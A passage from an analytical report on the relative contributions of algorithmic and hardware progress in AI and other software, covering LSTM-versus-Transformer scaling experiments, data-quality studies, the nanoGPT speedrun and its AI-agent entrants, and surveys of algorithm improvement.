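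Three kinds of improvement were hard to test at this size, so the estimates for them come from other people's work. They are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the weights, up to 3-fold for better training text, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these together with 7.9 gives about 76. Even with generous assumptions, then, the known improvements made small models less than 100 times more efficient, and 22,000 is about 290 times larger than 76.

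For models trained with about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms might have improved only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

### Two changes that grow with compute

To see whether larger models gained more, researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million weights up to 20 or 30 million. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable loss by about 19 percent for a modern Transformer and 14 percent for an LSTM.

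At these rates, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so each halving makes the Transformer's advantage 18 times larger. The advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments. If the trend continued to the amounts of compute researchers used in 2017, it would have been about 77-fold.

The gains from later improvements to the Transformer, by contrast, seem to be roughly constant within the range tested. A Transformer without four of the post-2017 changes followed nearly the same slope as the modern one, as did one trained with the simpler rule for adjusting weights.

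The second growing gain comes from a rule about how to spend compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models about 5.4 times larger and train them on only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after one of their models.

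The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule gains about 1.2-fold at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 18-fold at 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone can apply the better rule on any machine, since it only specifies the model's size. But one reason for the earlier mistake was that the models in the experiments were small. More development compute helped researchers correct it, and the correction became worthwhile as training compute grew.

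To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about what a notable model used that year.

| Change | Gain | Powers of ten | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From LSTMs to Transformers, scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Improvements that work equally well at all sizes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
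| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Measured in powers of ten, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent of the gain. The total gain of 3,360-fold is still less than 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, and better training text or many small, untested improvements may explain the difference.

As in chess, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on which program's performance one tries to match. In the fitted curves, a 2017-style Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would match an LSTM trained with roughly 1,400 times as much. But an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would match a Transformer trained with about 1/230 as much. For people satisfied with an LSTM's performance, the Transformer would have reduced training compute by the second factor, about 230.

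### Measuring from a different starting point

Because the Transformer's advantage grows, the yearly rate of software progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. A mixture-of-experts model is about twice as efficient as a dense one, in which every token uses all the weights.

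In the table, the first model's 1,000-fold advantage over an LSTM is an invented round number, but the growth rates are theirs.

| Year | Gain over a dense Transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,630 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,660 |
| 3 | 2 | 4,330 |

For the same set of models, software improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against dense Transformers. The models introduced no new methods over the three years covered, and the 63 percent growth comes from using more compute on a method from 2017.

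An estimate that uses an old reference algorithm can therefore show rapid software progress when developers are only building larger versions of what they already have. This is the clearest known way a hardware gain can look like a software gain. If the developers' compute stopped growing, the figures in the right-hand column would stop growing too.

### How much weight the result can bear

The largest training runs in these experiments used roughly 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five powers of ten, and small errors in the slopes greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves held in place at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in that test. According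 to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the paper implied a total of over 20,000-fold at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so the total has already proved much less stable than the finding that these two changes account for most of it.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while hardly anyone has studied how best to enlarge an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both designs in the same way and checked that LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one, but they could not rule out that better settings would give LSTMs a steeper slope. They also did not test different training texts or anything invented after 2023.

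Another problem is that the Transformer may have been worth having even on 1990s hardware. It already needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, which the Windows 98 computer from the previous section could perform in about a month. If the result holds at that size, a researcher in the 1990s could have benefited from a Transformer but lacked the idea. Later growth in compute made the idea hundreds of times more valuable.

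The evidence on small models is mixed, however. In a 2021 study of speech models, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found that LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes. Counting operations also leaves out one of the Transformer's main attractions, which is that it can process a whole passage at once on a graphics chip, though an old computer with a single processor would have gained nothing from that.

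### A second set of experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) drew a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* between compute-dependent improvements, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each, and compared how many steps each version needed to reach the same loss.

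| Improvement | Expected type | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored results. Both made the smaller model worse but barely harmed the larger one. This is consistent with the idea that some methods help only at scale, but neither method improved training at either size.

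The other half of the table fits the labels less well. The three improvements labeled "independent" together lost about half their value when the model doubled in size. If that trend continued, they would soon be worthless, which seems unlikely because large models still use them. Two model sizes and short training runs are too little evidence to establish a trend in either direction.

FlashAttention shows that counting operations can miss a gain in speed. It performs essentially the same arithmetic as ordinary attention, but in small blocks that stay in a graphics chip's fastest memory. It cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. The saving depends on modern chips calculating much faster than they can fetch data from their main memory, and it would be small on a machine without that imbalance.

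For the Transformer itself, Sanderson and colleagues relied on results that its inventors published in 2017. The basic version beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system, a group of older networks working together, with 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>, a 23-fold gain. A larger version showed a gain of about 50-fold over a similar group for English-to-French translation. Both figures are close to the 77-fold extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, and they come from full-size models of the time instead of miniature ones.

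*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a newsletter article about the same work, put the share of compute-dependent improvements in all historical gains at perhaps 99 percent. That figure exaggerates the difference between compute-dependent and compute-independent improvements. If we multiply the team's estimates within each group and count in powers of ten, the share is between 86 and 89 percent. This is close to the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues found, but it only weakly confirms their result, because the two teams counted partly different improvements and the Transformer dominates both totals.

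Josephson also reported an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI research might speed itself up. Davidson argued that if important improvements could be found only with the largest training runs, progress should have slowed as those runs became more expensive and rarer. He said it had not, perhaps because researchers can judge from smaller tests what will work at full size. Josephson answered that "small" tests at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of the fastest chips, far more than anyone had a few years earlier. Both may be right, since a test can be small compared with the final training run and still need more development compute than earlier researchers had.

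Small tests don't always predict large-scale results. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, reported that many changes look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Methods that fail in small tests but would work in large ones are a greater loss, because nobody finds out that they work.

### The case for better data

Some researchers think most of the gain came from better training text. In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the work behind the 22,000-fold estimate, compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If software had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. But both are Transformers, and the differences between them seem much too small to explain such a large gain.

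Ho found the best answer in an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Early developers trained on raw web pages. Later ones filtered the pages, chose the mixture of sources carefully, and added text that other models had written to teach particular skills. They also spent heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025.

Patel and Han (2026) ran something close to a cross test of this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the designs on the collections. The earliest pair was GPT-2 and OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest was OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb, a set of pages that a trained filter had picked as useful from a much larger part of the web. Because the loss depends on the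 text, they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of better text brought a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better models brought a 3.7-fold gain. Going from the oldest text and model to the newest brought a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains would multiply to 44-fold, so they again overstate what the improvements achieve together.

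This is the best evidence so far that Gundlach and colleagues left out something important, though it concerns small models. The largest runs used about a millionth of the compute of a leading model from 2024. Patel and Han suspected that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also thought newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A test at a fixed, small amount of compute doesn't measure that benefit.

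The choice of questions also affected the result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The questions were in ordinary English prose, so much of the Pile's content did not help. A programming test would probably have ranked the two datasets differently.

If better text is the main explanation, the claim about hardware is weaker in one respect. The models in this test benefited from a better selection of pages without needing a more powerful machine. A small model from 2019 could also have learned from better text with the same compute, much as LeCun's 1989 digit reader could have used modern training methods.

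Selecting that text also takes compute, because developers often find out which text is useful by training models on different samples and comparing them. Text written by other models requires even more compute beforehand. In an early example described by Epoch AI, a small network called DistilBERT learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with about 3 percent of its training compute. This looks like a software gain of more than thirtyfold only if we ignore the compute already used to train BERT. Stockfish's small network depends on Leela in the same way.

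The data and scale explanations are compatible, since better text could also make the loss fall faster as compute grows. But when training compute hardly grows, gains that depend on scale should almost stop, while gains from data can continue. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits the data explanation better.

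### How fast is software improving now?

Recent estimates of yearly progress range from less than twofold to about twentyfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single score for each model. To find out how much of the improvement came from compute alone, they looked at three families of models made by Meta, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. On average, a model's score rose by 0.168 whenever the natural logarithm of its compute rose by 1. The part of the score that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 a year in the leading models. The yearly gain is therefore

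*e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the model family. It was 5-fold and 4-fold for the first two generations of Meta's Llama models but 20-fold for Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why.

The table compares this result with others. The wide range in the first row, which reflects updated data, comes from a list compiled by Epoch AI, as do the 2025 estimates by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

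| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | 20 | 2–200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Patel and Han, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The first four rows come from published results of existing models, and the last two from experiments. The range for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only their test of different slopes. The experimental figures are lower partly because they cover a limited list of improvements and, in the last row, because the models were so small. They also leave out most of what developers now do after the main training on text, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as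 they would have from about ten times as much training compute, though they also need more compute for each answer.

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter was tenfold a year for all kinds of training together, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day.

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay, lists three that imply halving times of about six to eight months. One, for training, is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Another, for run-time compute, is based on the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. According to the essay, these similar numbers describe different kinds of progress with different causes.

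None of the estimates from published results can show how fast software would improve if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues calculated that scores would still rise by about 0.3 a year, more than half the 0.55 a year by which the leading models were improving. But they had too little data to test whether software gains are equally large at every amount of compute, so they had to assume it. If the Transformer's growing advantage is typical, some of that 0.3 also came from larger training runs and would disappear without them.

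## A language-model training contest on fixed hardware

Since May 2024, programmers have competed in the nanoGPT speedrun to train a small language model as quickly as possible on one type of machine. The contest is close to a direct test of how much software can improve when hardware doesn't change. By June 2026, entrants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 80 seconds.

### The rules and the records

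According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page, entrants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 graphics chips using FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on pages it has not seen, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Entrants may change almost anything except the text and the way it is cut into tokens. Because results vary by chance, they must also submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

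The target and the starting program both come from Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million weights. The later times in the table come from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems; *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account by one group of entrants, djdumpling; and Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026).

| Date | Time | Main change |
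|---|---:|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | better learning rate, rotary encoding |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimiser |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | several changes to the network's design |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 min | extra connections between layers |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 min | faster attention code |
| January 2025 | 2.9 min | smaller batches of text |
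| March 2026 | 85.6 s | many small changes since the last row |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | adjustable correction to attention |
| June 2026 | 79.7 s | – |

Training became 34 times faster in about two years, or 5.6-fold a year, but most of the gain came in the first eight months, when it became 15 times faster. A change in the timing rules then raised the January 2025 record to 3.0 minutes, and from there to June 2026 training sped up only 2.3-fold, or about 1.8-fold a year. That is still faster than Moore's law, which gives about 1.4-fold a year.

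The rapid early gains came partly from older research. Karpathy's baseline used much the same design as the original GPT-2 of 2019, so the first entrants could add five years of published improvements within months. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of the researchers who compared LSTMs with Transformers, therefore spreads the contest's gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year, close to the contest's later pace.

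### How the main changes work

**Muon** is a rule for adjusting the weights. The usual rule, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon treats all the weights between two layers as one table, or matrix, and works out the change to the whole table together. calwoo, in *Muon*, sets out three steps:

1. Add the latest gradient, the table of directions in which the error changes, to a fading total of earlier ones, *M*.
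2. Write *M* as *U*Σ*V*<sup>T</sup> and replace it with approximately *UV*<sup>T</sup>.
3. Subtract a small multiple of the result from the weights.

The second step is the new part. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns, and Σ lists how strong each pattern is. A few patterns usually dominate, so the network learns slowly from the rest. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal. Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would take too long, so Muon first shrinks the table until no strength exceeds 1. It then applies a formula five times that changes each strength *s* to

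3.4445*s* − 4.775*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

A pattern with strength 0.8 ends up at about 1.12, and one with strength 0.01 ends up at about 0.70. The first was 80 times stronger than the second and is now only 1.6 times stronger. The program can apply the formula to the whole table by multiplying matrices, which graphics chips do very quickly, so it never has to separate the patterns.

Muon needed about a third less text than AdamW to reach the target and added less than 2 percent to the running time. Günther Schulz had published its underlying repeated calculation in 1933, and the optimiser Shampoo pursued a similar aim in 2018. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, worked out many of Muon's details by experiment in another speed contest, which used small pictures. He did not need an enormous computer to find the method, but it would be less attractive on a machine that multiplied matrices slowly.

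Changes to the network brought a larger gain. The entry of 14 October 2024 squared the output of each rectified linear unit, rescaled the queries and keys that attention compares, and set the initial weights of some layers to zero. These and a few smaller changes cut the training time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2. Later entries added connections that carry information about the original tokens directly to deeper layers.

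Faster attention code saved 30 percent in a single step. Comparing every token in a 65,536-token sequence with all the earlier ones takes about 2.1 billion comparisons, and limiting each token to the previous 1,024 reduces that to about 67 million. Skipping comparisons saves time only if the code can do it efficiently on a graphics chip. A new library called FlexAttention made that easy, so the entrant mainly had to switch to it.

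**Lower precision** means storing numbers with fewer digits. Chips can move and multiply these shorter numbers faster, and training still works with some rounding. Entrants switched more of the calculation to 16-bit numbers in November 2024 and the network's last layer to 8-bit numbers in January 2025.

### Old ideas, new ideas and this particular chip

In April 2026, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas that entrants had substantially adapted made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the directly borrowed ideas account for more than half of the gain and the invented ones for about a seventh. Muon's first record accounts for about half of the invented ideas' share. The balance has since shifted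 toward new ideas, which were behind a third of the records after January 2025.

Some of the gains in all three groups depend on the design of the H100. According to Mintlify's documentation for nanochat, a related project of Karpathy's, nanochat's 8-bit training works only on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. FlashAttention 3, which entrants adopted in 2025, is also written for Hopper. These software gains were made on fixed hardware, but they would not have happened if that hardware had been an older chip.

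*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates the seconds saved by each change over part of 2025. Engineering changes, including FlashAttention 3, saved about 9 seconds, and changes to the learning method saved about 19. Engineering's share of the speed-up seems to be smaller over the whole contest. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations, and that doing them faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

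Most of the speedup came from training on less text. The baseline needed 10 billion tokens, while the 3-minute version needed 0.73 billion, or 14 times fewer. The time per token therefore improved by a factor of only 1.1. But two records in October 2024 made training 1.27 times faster just by spreading Muon's work across the chips and upgrading a software library. The factor of 1.1 is probably a net result, with efficient code offsetting the extra work that other improvements added to each token.

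Karpathy's baseline took 90 minutes on eight A100s, the previous generation of chips, according to an older copy of the contest page at Ecosyste.ms. One new generation of hardware therefore made the old software twice as fast. A full cross test would also run the latest code on A100s, where it would lose the benefit of 8-bit arithmetic and Hopper-specific code.

### Do the gains carry over to larger models?

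Entrants train one small model to one level of loss, so they can win with tricks that work only at that size and loss. Jordan doubts some of the methods would help much larger models. But he used the October 2024 version to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a set of common-sense questions for $233 instead of $576. That is a 2.5-fold saving, compared with roughly 3.5-fold for the small model at the time. The two figures use different targets, but they suggest most of the gain carried over to the larger model.

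*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers, with careful tuning for each. The fastest ones, including Muon, were 1.4 times faster than AdamW for models with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times faster for models with 1.2 billion. This suggests that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow, unlike the Transformer's, which increases.

A small change to Muon may prevent some of that decline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tested a version called MuonH, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. On models with 1.2 billion weights, ordinary Muon again saved about 10 percent, while MuonH gave a speed-up of 20 to 30 percent, and its lead grew in longer training runs. On a model with 8 billion weights, MuonH reached a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The experimenters chose the settings for that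 test by hand, so it is weaker evidence than the smaller tests.

Muon also seems to suit training on many chips. To use more chips efficiently, developers often increase the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each change to its weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that AdamW became unstable and gained less and less from larger batches, while Muon kept working well. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon offers a better tradeoff between total compute and training time than AdamW. A developer with a large cluster can therefore gain more from Muon than the comparisons on small models suggest, and that extra gain is hardware-enabled.

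Developers of large models have adopted Muon. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading open models, among those trained with it. This shows that Muon works at full scale, but not how much compute it saved. Karpathy has also moved many of the contest's improvements into nanochat. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he put the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 at about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper hardware and better training text contributed to that 600-fold fall, as did the contest's methods.

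The contest can also miss improvements that would help larger models. djdumpling and two classmates tried several newer optimisers that rely on long-running averages. These need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, but a record run in May 2026 lasted only about 1,450, so entrants have no reason to keep them. The students suspected that such methods might work in the contest's track for a larger model.

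### The compute behind the records

METR estimated from interviews and an AI system's reading of the code that entrants had spent about 1,650 hours on the contest by April 2026. At $150 an hour, that is about $250,000 of labour. Since January 2025, each 1 percent improvement had taken about 16 hours, and this figure had hardly changed. METR considers the estimates very uncertain.

Compute cost much less than labour. Two contributors who together set 25 of the records had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At about $3.44 an hour for an H100, that pays for roughly 1,000 chip-hours. If the ten contributors responsible for 90 percent of the speed-up had all spent that much, the total would be about 10,000 chip-hours and $35,000.

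Faster training also reduced the chip time each experiment needed. A thousand chip-hours allow about 170 baseline runs, or more than 5,000 runs at the speed of the 2026 records, not counting preparation. Entrants used many runs on ideas that failed. djdumpling's group tried a couple of dozen approaches before finding one that worked, which took about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds.

These amounts of compute are small only by the standards of the 2020s. One baseline run takes about 7.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, 16 times as many as training AlexNet took. On AlexNet's two graphics cards, it would have taken about three months. A similar contest in 2012 would have allowed only a few attempts a year, so better hardware made today's quick trial and error possible.

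The figures also leave out the work behind borrowed ideas. METR estimated that an invented improvement took about eight times as much labour per percentage point as a copied one, because the people who published the copied idea had already done most of the work. Some of those people had far more compute than the contest's entrants. If everyone's hardware had stopped improving in 2024, the entrants would still have had a large stock of published ideas, but new ones might have appeared more slowly.

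### AI systems as entrants

The contest has become a common test of whether AI systems can do research. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of an earlier record and asked them to reproduce the next improvement, for 19 records. The agents struggled even with detailed descriptions of the change.

Less than a year later, AI systems were contributing to new records. Four of the 77 records set up to March 2026 are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One of these agents found that a setting in the program had had no effect for months, which no human entrant had noticed.

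METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and model use, starting from the March 2026 record. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. Two older models found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. At about $3,300, Opus 4.8 had gained as much as METR would expect from people for the same money, but it fell behind at higher budgets. Experiments accounted for most of the cost, partly because METR's set-up kept 32 chips constantly available. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

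Agents have done better on a separate track, where entrants may change only the optimiser and a few related settings, and try to reach the target in the fewest steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs using 14,000 chip-hours, more than the rough total for the leading human contributors to the main contest. One agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. Both agents depended on methods that people had recently published, and they made no progress when Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas.

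In June 2026, Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, claimed to have cut the main record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, an improvement of about 3 percent.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test in August 2026, with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry at the time needed 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days on eight chips, closing 82 percent of the gap. It had probably learned about many relevant methods during training, and no model invented a fundamentally new one. Most models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones repeated experiments with doubtful results and returned to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program. The ranking barely changed when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers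 of experiments, so the leaders' advantage did not come simply from using more compute.

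## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the main measurements from each case so far, and its last column gives the clearest way in which growing compute helped programmers improve the software.

| Case | Hardware alone | Software alone | Interaction | How hardware helped software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D graphics | nearly 6,000-fold in 25 years (shaders per chip) | 6- to 60-fold from one method, ReSTIR | not measured | made old ideas practical |
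| Chess, 1994–2021 | 274 points | at least 435 points | up to 506 points | test games, training |
| Linear programs, about 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 9-fold | assumed to be 1 | memory for larger problems |
| Mixed-integer programs, same period | 20-fold | 50-fold | assumed to be 1 | large test runs |
| SAT problems, 1999–2019 | 27 more solved | 41 more solved | 70 more solved | some tuning for new machines |
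| Everyday software | 52-fold in about a decade | worse on old machines | nearly the whole gain | made abstraction affordable |
| Digit reader, 1989–2022 | no fewer errors | 60% fewer errors | none | quick experiments |
| AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 11-fold | 44-fold | 1 | quick experiments, design searches |
| Language models, to 2023 | about a million-fold | 3,360-fold or 22,000-fold | 88% of the smaller software figure grows with compute | methods that pay off at scale |
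| NanoGPT speedrun, 2024–2026 | 2-fold from one new chip | 34-fold | not measured | cheap experiments, chip-specific code |

The rows have different units and cover different periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. The chess row is approximate because its software figure comes from Stockfish 8 on a 486, while the other figures come from Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13.

In nearly all the cases the core idea is old. The cases differ in what delayed better software. A VAX could not hold a modern scene and the first IBM PC could not run a modern word processor, so nobody could have used most later graphics and everyday software much earlier. But a computer of the 1980s could run cutting planes, and LeCun's workstation could have trained with dropout. In those cases, people mostly lacked the idea or the willingness to try it.

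As in chess and image recognition, the size of each contribution also depends on the target result testers choose, so some differences between the rows come from that choice rather than from the kind of software.

No row has a figure for development compute, so every number in the software column may include some help from hardware.

### Does software improve as fast as hardware?

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected whatever measurements she could find on SAT solvers, game programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation programs and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

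| Area | Pace of improvement | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|
| SAT competitions | about 10% less time a year | nearly constant hardware |
| Chess | about 50 points a year | about half |
| Go | one handicap stone a year | about half |
| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | varies | about half |
| Mixed-integer programs | speed doubles every year | constant hardware |

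The 50 to 100 percent range summarizes very different areas, and SAT and mixed-integer programming both fall outside it. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years cuts running time by 29 percent a year. A cut of 10 percent a year, as in SAT, is about 0.15 doublings, or 30 percent of hardware's half a doubling. Mixed-integer programming, at one doubling a year, improved at 200 percent of hardware's rate.

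Grace described the survey as "a collection of first glances" and worried about selection. People write about problems that have improved a lot, so a survey of published examples overstates the usual pace. In her SAT data, on one of the problems that the researcher João Marques-Silva had picked to illustrate progress, the time fell from 311 seconds with a 1994 solver to 0.02 seconds with a 1996 solver, over 15,000-fold in two years. In the SAT competitions, whose organisers do not choose problems to advertise progress, solvers improved by about 10 percent a year. Grace also noted that her physics figures came from a report that seemed intended to win support for large simulations.

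Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, made the same complaint about the 43-million-fold speed-up, which the President's council had used to support a claim about algorithms in many areas. To get a fairer sample, they went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and listed every problem important enough to appear in a textbook. This gave them 113 algorithm families, each made up of the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list.

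They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case work grows with the size of the problem. Searching *n* items one by one takes up to *n* steps. A method that needs only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps is 15 times faster for 100 items and about 4 million times faster for 100 million.

About half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, usually because an early method needed exponentially more work as the problem grew and a later one did not. In the rest, the improvement depended heavily on problem size.

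| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly gain of the median family |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

*Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, puts the improvement in hardware since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or about 32 percent a year. The median algorithm family would overtake hardware only on problems with about a trillion items.

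The three rows use the same algorithms and differ only in the size of the problem. A computer of the 1970s could not have held a billion items, so larger memories raised the value of existing algorithms, just as larger training runs raised the value of the Transformer.

Finding these algorithms needed much less hardware, because a mathematician can prove how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem without running the algorithm. One family of algorithms finds the best arrangement for a search tree, a structure for looking up stored items. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about *n*³ steps, and that same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to about *n* log *n*. For 1,000 items, ignoring constant factors, the second reduction alone is a 100,000-fold gain. No plausible improvement in hardware could have made the exponential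 method usable at that size, whereas the new algorithms were immediately useful on the computers of the time.

The survey covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer, which leaves out neural networks and chess programs. It also misses new methods that usually run faster but have the same worst case, and many improvements in solvers are of this kind. It is the best evidence on textbook algorithms, but it can't be used to estimate how fast most of the software in the first table improved.

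### How much computing power explains

The economists Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of performance and compute in five fields. They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute, then measured how much of the variation in performance the line accounted for.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times as much compute | Variation explained |
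|---|---:|---|---:|
| Chess | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The evidence for some rows is much weaker than for others. The protein figure rests on five programs, because almost none of about 200 papers reported compute use. For oil, Thompson and colleagues first removed a downward trend that arises because the easy wells are drilled first. Compute explains 85 percent of what was left. They dropped three other oil companies for lack of reliable data. For weather forecasts further ahead, the share explained by compute falls to as little as 73 percent.

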